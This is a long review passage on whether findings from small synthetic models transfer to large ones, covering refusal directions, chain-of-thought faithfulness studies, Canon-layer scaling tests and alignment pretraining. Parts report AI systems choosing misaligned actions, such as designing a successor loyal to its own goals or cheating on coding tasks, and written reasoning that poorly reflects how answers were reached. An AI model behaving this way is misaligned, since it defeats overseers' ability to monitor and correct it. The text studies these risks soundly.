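In larger models, recognising harm and refusing appear to be separate steps. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, found that harmful and harmless requests were easiest to tell apart in the ninth layer, while the change that accompanies refusal kept growing into the late layers. The directions for harm and refusal were almost perpendicular, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16 in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. It also found that the information behind a refusal was harm in two of four models, broader moral content in one, and unclear in the fourth.

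Refusal in large models may also be less uniform than in the synthetic one. After DPO, a single direction accounted for 62% of the variation among unsafe requests in the synthetic model, compared with 12% for safe requests. The single null token may be partly responsible. Labunets gives a simple measure of how varied the first tokens of a set of refusals are:

effective number of directions = 1 / (share of the most common first token)

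If every refusal begins with the same token, the result is 1, the lowest possible value. When Labunets fine-tuned OLMo-2 on refusals with more varied openings, the changes in its activations spread over more directions. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions that control refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.

Some developers have also moved away from fixed refusals. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI used refusal training for o3, but for GPT-5 Thinking it used "safe-completion" training, which focuses on whether the output is safe. A null token is a poor substitute for the answers this newer training aims to produce, which have to be both safe and useful.

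*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea of a separate switch. The team took the main directions of the weight change from alignment training in five Llama and Qwen models, including Llama-2 7B, and checked whether they were specific to safety. Further fine-tuning on maths and on harmful answers both had more effect along these directions than along random ones. When the team fine-tuned models on a mixture of the two and removed these directions from the update, maths ability and harmfulness fell together. Results were similar after fine-tuning base models only on safe answers, so the other training that chat models receive does not explain the overlap. A developer therefore probably can't protect a model's refusals just by blocking changes along a few directions.

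Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the activations of harmful and harmless prompts span overlapping sets of directions. This is consistent with the clusters, because two groups can share a direction and still occupy different positions along it. For example, if the activations of harmless prompts lie near +5 on a line and those of harmful prompts lie near −5, their directions overlap completely, but the two groups are easy to tell apart.

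The weight results are compatible with the synthetic study for a similar reason. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the weight change's output directions, which are u in the earlier formula. In the synthetic model, the evidence for a switch came from v, the part that determines which requests the change affects. Neither study reports testing v in Llama.

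## Written reasoning: a disputed inference from tiny models

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers would like to read these steps for warning signs, such as a plan to mislead a user, but the written reasoning may not be the process that produces the answer. This is hard to check in a large model because no program can reliably tell whether each step, written in ordinary language, follows from the last. A program can check the steps of small models trained on artificial problems. One study of such models led to a public dispute about how much a toy result can show.

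### Two operations on four letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models from scratch on strings of four letters, of which there are 26⁴, or 456,976. Their setup, DataAlchemy, has two basic operations:

- Rotate replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on in the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A.
- Shift moves the first letter to the end.

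Each training example contains a string, the names of two operations, a written step showing the string after the first operation, and the answer. For ACIA with "rotate, shift", the written step is NPVN and the answer is PVNN.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on combinations of operations that were missing from their training data:

| Trained on | Tested on | Written step correct | Answer correct |
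|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate, rotate | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 100% |
| The other three combinations | Rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate, shift | Shift, rotate | 0% | 100% |

When a model trained on the other three combinations had to rotate twice, it rotated once and then shifted. It turned AAAD into NNNQ and then into NNQN, although the right answer was AAAD. Its few correct answers were coincidences, because rotating and shifting have the same effect on strings such as ANAN. There are 26 such strings, or 0.006% of the total. Models trained on a single combination, either "rotate, shift" or "shift, shift", never completed two rotations correctly.

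The perfect answers in the last row are also partly a coincidence, because rotating and shifting give the same result in either order. Zhao and colleagues call the reasoning in these cases unfaithful. But a model that shifts ACIA first and writes CIAA has taken a valid step towards PVNN, and although it ignored the requested order, that step may accurately describe how it reached the answer. When the researchers added a third operation for which order matters, models trained on one order got both the steps and the answers wrong when tested on the other.

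Changes in length had similar effects. Models trained on four-letter strings scored 0% on strings of two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, omitting the D and so matching the four-letter length used in training. Models trained on two-step problems also failed on one-step and three-step problems.

In the format tests, a program inserted meaningless tokens into the question, or deleted or replaced existing ones. Accuracy fell as the share of altered tokens rose, and insertions lowered it the most. Some of this loss was unavoidable, since no solver can recover a letter that a meaningless token has replaced.

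Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "largely a brittle mirage". They argue that it replays patterns from training and fails when a problem differs even moderately from them, and they extend this conclusion to large pretrained models. Early coverage did too. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, for example, presented the study as evidence about whether large language models can think.

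### What the training data left open

The failure in the combinations test has a simpler explanation than an inability to reason. In the three training combinations, an initial rotation was always followed by a shift. A model that learned "after rotating first, shift" would make no mistakes in training, so training did not favour the intended rule. The bracket-classifying models faced the same kind of ambiguity. With only two operations, the training data also contained very little evidence that operations can combine freely.

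Another test used letters that had not appeared in the training questions, and accuracy was again zero. A model trained from scratch doesn't know the alphabet, so it cannot work out how to rotate a letter unless the training text shows it. This doesn't explain why the models also failed at shifting, which works the same way for any letter.

The models also began to handle a new combination after fine-tuning on about 0.015% of the unseen data, or roughly 70 strings if the share refers to the full set. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of the model's training data. But 70 examples cannot teach the answers to more than 450,000 strings one by one, so the model must have generalized from them, probably by reusing operations it had already learned.

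The paper also offers a theorem, which in its current form limits the error on new problems:

test error ≤ training error + 2B × Δ + B × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss on one example, Δ is the distance between the training and test data on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. If the tested combination never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. The test error can never exceed B, so the bound then adds no information. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the error. A program that applies the operations perfectly stays within that limit at any distance from the training data, so the theorem cannot explain why these models failed.

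### Goedecke's objection

In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke accepts that the toy models failed but rejects the conclusion about reasoning models. His argument has three premises.

Goedecke's first objection is that the task is computation rather than reasoning. Someone who reasons chooses between approaches and can abandon one that isn't working. Reasoning models do this in ordinary language, with phrases such as "wait, what if we tried". Rotating four letters involves no choice of approach, and the training examples contain no mistakes to notice and correct. Goedecke also argues that reasoning probably requires language. That is more doubtful, since a search program can also try a route, reach a dead end and go back, but his objection depends only on the point about choice and revision.

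His second premise is that the model, which he puts at about 600,000 parameters, may be too small. That is below the usual range even for tiny models. He argues that such a model can learn to apply operations in sequence but may be unable to separate them into parts it can recombine. He believes developers didn't build reasoning models until 2024 because earlier models, including GPT-3.5, weren't capable enough.

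The third objection is that if failing on unfamiliar problems shows that reasoning is an illusion, then human reasoning is an illusion too. People also rely on templates, get distracted by irrelevant details and reason badly outside their own field. This is a fair criticism of the word "mirage", but it matters less for safety, because a developer who wants to rely on a model's reasoning needs to know when it fails, whether or not people fail in the same way.

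### The reply from larger models

The best reply is in the current version of the paper. Zhao and colleagues now report on twelve models trained from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and on two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct. They fine-tuned the pretrained models on the letter task and repeated the tests:

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same task as in training | 100% | 100% |
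| New combination of familiar operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| At least one new operation | 0% | 0% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5% noise in the question | 32.3% | 9.96% |
| 30% noise in the question | 1.09% | 0.22% |

The models trained from scratch also failed in the same way at every size. These results make it hard to blame the failures on too few parameters. Zhao and colleagues can also cite them in reply to the point about computation, arguing that a model lacks something most kinds of reasoning need if it cannot recombine two operations it performs perfectly.

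But a model trained only on letter strings lacks the varied practice that a reasoning model gets, even if it has 3 billion parameters. The pretrained models had that variety, but were then fine-tuned for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about three million examples in one rigid format. Qwen3-14B then got 0% on one-step problems, though it solved the harder two-step problems perfectly. This is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can make a capable model inflexible, but weak evidence about how the same model reasons when it hasn't been trained to follow a fixed template.

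### Mazes with someone else's working

A separate set of experiments supports a more modest claim. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Some models also learned to write out a search before giving the path. The search came from A*, a standard algorithm that keeps a list of cells it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest value of:

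f = steps from the start + estimated steps to the goal

The estimate is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. For example, a cell that is 12 steps from the start, and five columns and three rows from the goal, has f = 12 + 8 = 20. The written search, or trace, records each cell when A* adds it to the list and again when A* explores it, so a program can replay the trace and check every operation.

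Valmeekam and colleagues compared three kinds of training data. One had only mazes and answers, one added the correct traces, and one shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the search for a different maze. The answers were correct in all three. The table gives the share of 1,000 test mazes for which a model found a valid path, with 500,000 mazes in each training set:

| Training mazes | Traces | Loop-free mazes | Random-wall mazes | Cave-like mazes |
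|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Loop-free | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | Swapped | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random-wall | Correct | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random-wall | Swapped | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Swapped traces helped at least as much as correct ones in nearly every test, even though none of the traces these models wrote was valid for the maze in the question. A second pair of random-wall models, with different starting parameters, gave a similar result, with 86.8% for swapped traces and 64.9% for correct ones.

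It isn't clear why irrelevant traces help. They still contain general information, such as which coordinates are next to each other, and they give the model more tokens to compute over. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a trace may work like an addition to the prompt that makes a good answer more likely, whether or not a person can interpret it. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first but recovered as the swapped share approached 100%, so it may matter more that traces are consistent than that they are correct.

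The evidence is less clear for models trained on correct traces. When the loop-free model found a valid path in a loop-free maze, its trace was also valid 97.7% of the time. That is a close connection, since one wrong operation invalidates the trace. The connection weakened on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. In a separate experiment, only 51.8% of correct answers to the hardest group had valid traces.

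Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers could further weaken the link between a model's written steps and its answers. It raised the random-wall model's accuracy on the kind of maze it was trained on from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct answers whose written steps were valid fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Developers train reasoning models with similar rewards, so those models' answers may improve while their written steps become a worse guide to them.

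The benefit of swapped traces did not carry over to a pretrained model. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes and found 99.7% accuracy with answers alone, 100% with correct traces and 98.0% with swapped traces. On a different type of loop-free maze, with long corridors, accuracy was 78.2%, 99.3% and 76.6%. Swapped traces did not improve on answer-only training in either test, while correct traces clearly helped with the long corridors. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent with their main result because the model with swapped traces did far better than the model before fine-tuning, but answer-only training is the better comparison.

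### Why the weaker claim survives

Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that written reasoning need not be meaningful, and that better answers do not prove that it is. One clear counterexample is enough to establish this, and the maze models provide one. The argument does not depend on whether those models reason, whether they are large enough to do so, or how people would perform. The A* traces also include unsuccessful branches, so the maze task has some of the choice that Goedecke finds missing from the letter strings.

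In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model's written steps lead to its answer in a way that someone could check logically. They likewise set aside whether models reason as people do. They exclude tool calls from their criticism, since a command to run a program has an effect outside the model whatever the surrounding text means. A monitor that checks a model's actions therefore avoids this problem.

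A counterexample cannot show how often written reasoning is irrelevant in large models, so researchers have to test those models directly. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study of openly available reasoning models in which 30 to 60% of the written steps had minimal effect on the answers to maths questions. Many other steps did matter by that measure. Researchers can identify them by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes as it should, as they did with the boards inside Othello-GPT. The maze results do not include such a test, so they do not show how much the models trained on correct traces used what they wrote.

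Valmeekam and colleagues advise against relying on written reasoning to monitor models in safety-critical work, and recommend checking the answers independently. That is sensible when a program can verify the answer, as it can with a path through a maze. When no such check exists, partly reliable reasoning may still be useful evidence, but reasoning that looks harmless is not enough to conclude that a model is safe.

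### Reasoning models on new problems

The strong claim that written reasoning breaks down just beyond the training data fits the best models of late 2026 poorly. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with access to the web and 46 without it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the physicists found errors in their own solutions.

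One problem, which resembles the letter-string tests, is to calculate a quantity from black-hole physics in four-dimensional spacetime. The closest published calculation uses five dimensions. Two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, copied five-dimensional formulas that don't apply, much as the letter models repeated the nearest familiar combination. Astra and Opus solved the problem with the same web access. Language models can therefore fail by copying a familiar pattern, but this is not a fixed limit on what they can do.

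Zhao and colleagues could reply that these problems are close to the training data. Chandra and colleagues describe them as extensions of known results by known techniques, and the high scores without web access suggest that the models have memorized much of the literature. This reply is harder to make about the open problems in mathematics that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The reply also makes the claim hard to test. With letter strings, researchers can define the distance from the training data before they see results, but if they call a physics problem "close" only because a model solved it, no success could count against the theory.

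The physics scores do not weaken the maze result, because Chandra and colleagues graded only the final answers. A model could solve all 50 problems and still write steps that poorly describe how it solved them.

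## Predictions from small models tested at up to 8 billion parameters

The surest way to find out whether a result from tiny models carries over to larger ones is to use it to predict how larger models will behave, then train them. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu has done this for language model design, in the most direct test of transfer so far. Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2025), from the same series as the biography experiments, uses synthetic tasks and models mostly below 100 million parameters to find which designs learn best. Part 4.2 (2025) tests those findings in models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

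### Five tasks, one skill each

Each of the five synthetic corpora in Part 4.1 mainly exercises one skill:

- Depo (reasoning depth): follow a chain of links for a given number of steps.
- Brevo (reasoning breadth): list everything an item depends on, directly or indirectly, in a valid order.
- Capo (knowledge capacity): store invented biographies, with a score in bits per parameter.
- Mano (knowledge manipulation): work out sums such as (5 × 7) + (3 − 9), modulo 23, from memorized tables.
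- Lano (language structure): write long strings that obey a grammar with nested rules.

In Depo, the items form a closed loop, such as A → D → B → C → A. The model sees the links in random order, followed by a question:

> Links: B→C, A→D, C→A, D→B
>
> Question: what is three steps after A?

The answer is C, reached through D and B. The model has to answer immediately, so it must do all three steps inside the network. The hardest versions have loops of up to 375 items or questions of up to 16 steps.

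The models for every task except Capo had 8 or 12 layers and a width of 512 or 768, or about 25 to 85 million parameters in their layers. Luck affects when a model progresses from two-step to three-step questions, so Allen-Zhu compared designs across three levels of difficulty and four model sizes, and kept the best of several learning rates. Every design got the same data in the same order for the same number of steps. The scores therefore measure how quickly a design learns a skill, and a design with a low score might still learn it with more training.

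### The Canon layer

Suppose a text contains "Anya Forger" and later "Anya" again, and the model has to predict "Forger". Attention usually needs two layers to do this, as in the toy model used to test parameter decomposition. One layer copies "Anya" forward to the position of "Forger", and the next finds it there. The first step moves information by only one token, but it uses attention, which can search the whole text.

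A Canon layer does this short-range copying directly. It adds to each position a weighted sum of the activations there and at the three positions before it:

new h(t) = h(t) + w₀ h(t) + w₁ h(t−1) + w₂ h(t−2) + w₃ h(t−3)

Here h(t) is the list of numbers at position t, and each w is a learned list of the same length, multiplied entry by entry. Canon layers are named after the musical canon, in which a melody returns after a fixed delay. The full version has them at four points in each transformer layer, before and inside both attention and the MLP. It adds at most about 0.5% to a tiny model's parameters.

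In one version of Depo, an ordinary transformer was almost always wrong on four-step questions, while a transformer with Canon layers was right more than half the time on eight-step ones. Across the tasks, Allen-Zhu reports that Canon layers gave two to four times the reasoning depth, about 30% more breadth and 10 to 15% more knowledge capacity.

Saving one attention layer could not produce such a large gain in depth. Adding Canon layers to the first transformer layer alone recovered only a small part of the gain. In some runs, models with and without Canon layers learned one-step questions equally fast and differed only on longer chains. Allen-Zhu attributes the gain to Canon layers letting training adjust more directly what earlier positions store, so the model progresses faster from short chains to long ones.

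The second group of predictions concerns linear models. These replace attention with a memory of fixed size that the model updates at every token, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. Gated linear attention (GLA) has the simplest update: it fades the old memory and adds the new token. Gated DeltaNet (GDN) checks what the memory already holds and writes only a correction. Mamba2's update is also elaborate. On the synthetic tasks, GLA with Canon layers roughly matched both. Allen-Zhu concluded that the elaborate updates may mostly be another way to mix neighbouring tokens.

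### Matched pairs at full scale

For Part 4.2, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch on one or two trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC, a filtered web corpus partly reworded by language models. Sixteen were transformers in the style of Meta's Llama, and the other 48 were linear models. The transformers formed eight matched pairs. Both models in a pair had the same data, data order, random seed and learning rate, but only one had Canon layers.

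The table gives scores without and with Canon layers, at the better of two learning rates. The first column of scores is an average over 13 tests of knowledge and common sense. One of the 13 is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. BabiLong consists of questions about facts scattered through filler text.

| Parameters and tokens | 13 tests | MMLU | BabiLong | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
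| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 36.0 → 45.3 | 25% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 → 58.7 | 45.5 → 46.8 | 34.1 → 43.7 | 37% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 42.4 → 49.4 | 32% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 51.3 → 55.3 | 28% |

The gains on the 13 tests are small but consistent. In all four settings, the lower-scoring model with Canon layers beat the higher-scoring one without them. A weak baseline probably doesn't explain the gains, because the ordinary eight-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points higher on ten of these tests than a model Nvidia trained on the same data with the same number of tokens.

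The last column comes from the MMLU scores during training:

saving = 1 − (tokens the Canon model needs to reach the ordinary model's final score / tokens the ordinary model used)

At eight billion parameters, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score after about 720 billion tokens instead of a trillion. Allen-Zhu rounds this saving to 30%. Other reasonable ways of smoothing the curve or choosing the target score give 25 to 34%. The saving in time is smaller because Canon layers slow each training step. The original code slowed training by about 13%, so a 30% saving in tokens cut training time by about 20%. Newer code reduces the slowdown to 2 or 3%.

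### Why ordinary experiments missed the gain

Academic researchers often compare designs using models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Allen-Zhu did the same in Part 4.1 and found no clear benefit from Canon layers in ordinary transformers, because scores varied too much between training runs. Across eight runs of one design that differed only in their random seeds, scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, by 3 points on a yes-or-no reading test, and by 9 points on a test of retrieving information from documents. A single comparison could not distinguish a true gain of one point from this random variation. Scores still differed widely when runs used the same data order and differed only in their starting parameters.

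The larger runs used better text and at least ten times as many tokens, and Allen-Zhu cannot say which of these made the gain visible. Each larger run used only one seed because of the cost. All eight pairs favoured Canon layers, which partly makes up for this. If Canon layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, the probability of that result would be 1 in 256.

Runs of ordinary size can still detect the effect in loss, which is less noisy than test scores. Tian, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Convolution for Large Language Models*, tried a similar layer at each of 17 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and trained every version on a 100-billion-token corpus. Sixteen of the 17 had a lower training loss than the original. Allen-Zhu prefers test scores because loss averages over all the text and can hide a weakness in one skill, but for this question loss would have given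 the right answer with less compute.

### Which predictions held

The table compares the small-model findings with both sets of larger runs. It follows a similar table in Part 4.2, but its assessments of some results are more cautious.

| Finding in small models | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, 1 to 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve transformers | No clear gain | Held in all eight pairs |
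| With Canon layers, using less position information helps with longer texts | Held | Consistent, but not tested separately |
| More Canon layers help GLA most, then GDN, then Mamba2 | Not visible | Held for GLA and GDN; mixed for Mamba2 |
| With Canon layers, GLA matches GDN and beats Mamba2 | Within the noise | Held on the 13-test average |
| A smaller output gate improves GLA and GDN | Not visible | Reported to hold, but without published results |
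| Linear models retrieve facts from a text less reliably | Visible, but less convincing | Held |
| Linear models are slower to learn reasoning in several steps | Could not be tested | Could not be tested |

The most surprising success is that GLA nearly matched GDN once the extra Canon layers were added. Without those layers, GDN led by 0.4 to 1.1 points on the 13 tests. Adding them brought the two within 0.3 points at every size, with nearly identical training losses, although GDN kept a one-point lead on MMLU at eight billion parameters.

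Which architectures gain most from Canon layers is less certain. The layers reduced training loss most for GLA and least for Mamba2 at every size. But at three billion parameters, Mamba2 gained 1.2 points on the 13 tests, as much as GLA and more than GDN, which gained 0.5. At 1.3 billion, Canon layers lowered Mamba2's MMLU score from 45.4 to 43.1, which contradicts the claim in Part 4.1 that they never hurt.

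The prediction about retrieval held clearly. Allen-Zhu gave each model five sentences stating people's birth years, mixed with unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for one of the years. With 2,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, both eight-billion-parameter transformers answered correctly more than 97% of the time, while the best linear model of that size did so 68% of the time. This gap did not appear on the 13 standard tests, where GLA and GDN with Canon layers scored higher than any transformer of the same size.

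The last prediction remains open because no model did well enough on the test to show which design would learn the skill faster. Three sentences each gave a person's birth year, and three more each said that someone else was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model then had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time, and nearly every model scored close to that. The eight-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50%, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added.

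Far smaller transformers had followed chains of 8 or 16 links in Depo, where every training example required the skill. Allen-Zhu recommends adding such examples early in pretraining. The larger models therefore probably failed because web text provides so little practice. If so, Depo predicts how designs would compare on training data that teaches multi-step reasoning, unlike the data in these runs.

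Even the successful predictions gave only the direction of an effect, not its size. A doubling of reasoning depth in small models does not correspond to a specific gain in MMLU points.

### What each approach costs

One run with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens takes about 40,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips and costs roughly $100,000. A synthetic run takes 10 to 128 hours on the slightly older H100. Allen-Zhu puts the difference between synthetic runs and large runs of all sizes at a factor of 100 to 1,000. The 64 large runs used about 1.2 million GPU-hours, or around $3 million at the same hourly price, and preparing them took nearly as much again.

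The compute advantage of synthetic tasks shrinks for a complete comparison. Testing two designs on one synthetic task, with three difficulty levels, four model sizes and four learning rates, takes 96 runs and at most about 12,000 GPU-hours. Testing two eight-billion-parameter designs at two learning rates each takes 160,000 GPU-hours, which is still at least 13 times as many. The synthetic comparison can also measure skills that the large models never acquire.

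### Evidence from other teams

Allen-Zhu made the predictions, chose the tests and ran them. The transformers' parameters are public, but the linear models' are not, so checking the linear models requires retraining them. The published versions also don't show whether the GDN prediction came before the large runs. The small-model results for GDN first appeared in a revision of Part 4.1, and the current version already mentions the large runs.

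In the transformer pairs, the models with Canon layers also applied rotary position encoding, which encodes the distance between tokens, to only a quarter of the usual dimensions, so the gains reflect the combined effect of both changes.

Other teams have tested similar layers without changing the position encoding. In *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) added one inside attention. In a 1.8-billion-parameter model, it lowered perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 11.71 to 11.50 and raised average test scores from 58.4 to 58.9. In a 305-million-parameter model, it also lowered perplexity, but test scores fell slightly. Layers whose weights depend on the current token did better at both sizes.

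Tian and colleagues report average gains of 1.6 to 3.8 points on seven tests, but much of the improvement comes from one small test of pronoun resolution. In the setting with the largest average gain, the score on that test rose from 36.5% to 54.8%, where guessing should score about 50%. Without that test, the average gain in this setting falls from 3.8 points to 1.3, and in another setting it becomes a small loss. They also found that adding a second layer after the MLP gave slightly worse results than using only the one inside attention, whereas the gains in Part 4.1 accumulated.

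Together, these studies support the claim that mixing neighbouring tokens helps transformers, but not every detail of the Canon design. Adoption by developers adds little evidence. Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, has four of these mixing layers in each transformer layer, but Raschka points out in notes on its architecture that the release includes no experiment isolating their effect.

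### What a test of a safety prediction would need

Predictions about network design are easier to test than predictions about safety, because a Canon layer performs the same operation in a model of any size and a better average score is enough to count as success. One safety prediction that could be tested comes from experiments with bilingual stories, which found that less unlabelled Spanish leaks into the rest of a model as the model grows.

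Researchers would first have to publish the prediction, including what result would refute it. They could then train matched models on the same data in the same order, as Allen-Zhu did, but with several seeds. Training a masked, a filtered and an ordinary model with three seeds each would take nine runs. At the prices above, the nine runs would cost about $900,000 for models with 8 billion parameters, or $160,000 for models with 1.3 billion.

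The ordinary model must also have the ability that the method is meant to remove. If it can only guess at questions about hazardous biology, a removal method can't lower its score, and every method will look equally safe. Researchers could choose a harmless subject that the model learns well, or add invented facts to the training text so they know exactly what the method should remove.

Besides average scores, the test would need to include serious attempts to restore the ability, preferably by people who did not design the method, with more retraining text for larger models. It would also need to include assistant fine-tuning, which Allen-Zhu left out because it adds noise to a comparison of designs. GRAM's scaling runs, which reached five billion parameters, come closest to such a test, but the method's designers ran them.

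## Which conclusions carry over to real models

Allen-Zhu could check the predictions about Canon layers by training 64 large models. Few safety results from tiny models have had a test like that, so the case for applying them to real models usually depends on an argument with three premises:

- The artificial data share the feature of real data that causes the effect.
- Nothing else in real training overrides that cause.
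- A larger model responds to the cause in the same way.

A model trained on invented biographies could recite them but not answer questions about them, because each fact had appeared only in fixed wording. A commercial model should fail in the same way if some documents in its training data appear only as exact copies, if no other text teaches it to link such facts to names, and if its size makes no difference. The second condition may often not hold. In the experiment, adding varied biographies of "celebrities" to the training data taught the model to make that link.

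König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, put the problem more formally. They define the effect of a change to a training recipe, which includes the architecture, the data, the random seeds and everything else a developer controls:

effect for a recipe = average outcome with the change − average outcome without it

Tiny models give good estimates of this effect for their own recipe, since researchers can train both versions several times. External validity depends on whether the effect is similar for a large model's recipe. König and colleagues point out that small runs alone can't answer this, however many there are, so someone has to train larger models as well.

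Construct validity is whether researchers changed and measured what they meant to. They also consider small models fairly safe on this count, because experimenters usually make the same change and measure the same outcome as they would at full scale. Experiments with synthetic corpora often lack this advantage. When Spanish stands in for virology, or a single null token for a refusal, a result might not apply to a large model even if size made no difference.

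### What artificial corpora leave out

Researchers set clear boundaries between the subjects in a synthetic corpus, but real subjects overlap, as biology and medicine do. Results about separating knowledge are therefore most likely to carry over to subjects that overlap little with the rest of the data.

Labeling errors in real data are also systematic, whereas those in the experiments on Spanish were random. A classifier for dangerous biology might miss every text that uses an unfamiliar name for a pathogen. Researchers could imitate this by hiding the labels of a whole group of stories, such as all stories about the sea.

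Real facts also vary widely in how often they appear. In the biography experiments, training repeated each fact a hundred times or more, while a web corpus may mention an obscure fact once. König and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in privacy research. To estimate how much a model reveals about its pretraining data, researchers often fine-tune it on private text for several passes. But a model usually forgets a document it was trained on only once, early in pretraining, so this method overestimates the leakage. A tiny model trained on the same biographies hundreds of times could likewise mislead researchers about how large models store facts that appear rarely in their training data.

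Finally, most synthetic corpora contain no discussion of AI systems, and the models trained on them never become an assistant with a character. Eldan and Li's models continue stories about Lily. Their training data contains nothing about what an AI system might do if its developers decided to replace it, and the models have no role in which to make such a choice. Much of AI safety is about these choices. A researcher could add invented text about AI systems to the stories, but the model would also need to understand a complicated scenario and weigh two courses of action. The main experiments on these choices have therefore used much larger models.

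### Training on text about AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI systems makes it more likely to misbehave when it acts as an AI system. The study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most documents about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AI systems faced a tempting choice and chose badly (for one model) or well (for the other). Each run took around 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips.

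The test had 4,174 questions, each giving the model a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and has to decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. For 2,671 of the questions, Tice and colleagues had generated synthetic documents about similar scenarios, nearly 3,000 of each kind per question. The other 1,503 came from textbook material that they kept out of the synthetic documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning:

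| Training text | Questions with related documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems choosing badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI systems choosing well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, including on scenarios the synthetic documents did not cover. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. The bad examples made no difference on the textbook questions, and a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so 51% could mean that the model had no preference. The filtered model is better evidence that ordinary text about AI has some bad influence. But the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining documents, including many that had nothing to do with misbehaviour, so it isn't certain which part of the removed text mattered.

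Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same assistant training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read good examples made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model that had read bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, so an experimenter who stopped after pretraining would have got the direction of this effect wrong. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily target a bad behaviour that the model has learned clearly.

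### A follow-up with a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes experiments with the same collection of documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from 2025. During midtraining, a stage between the main part of pretraining and fine-tuning, one version was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that chose well, and another on the same number about systems that chose badly. A third version skipped this stage. All three were then trained to solve math and coding problems, with no safety training.

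On the questions from the earlier study, the three versions came out in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In conversations, the good and bad examples had similar effects on most tests, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, the version trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good ones. OpenAI suggests that any text about AI alignment may make the subject more prominent in the model, whether the examples are good or bad. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, the three versions showed no significant difference on average.

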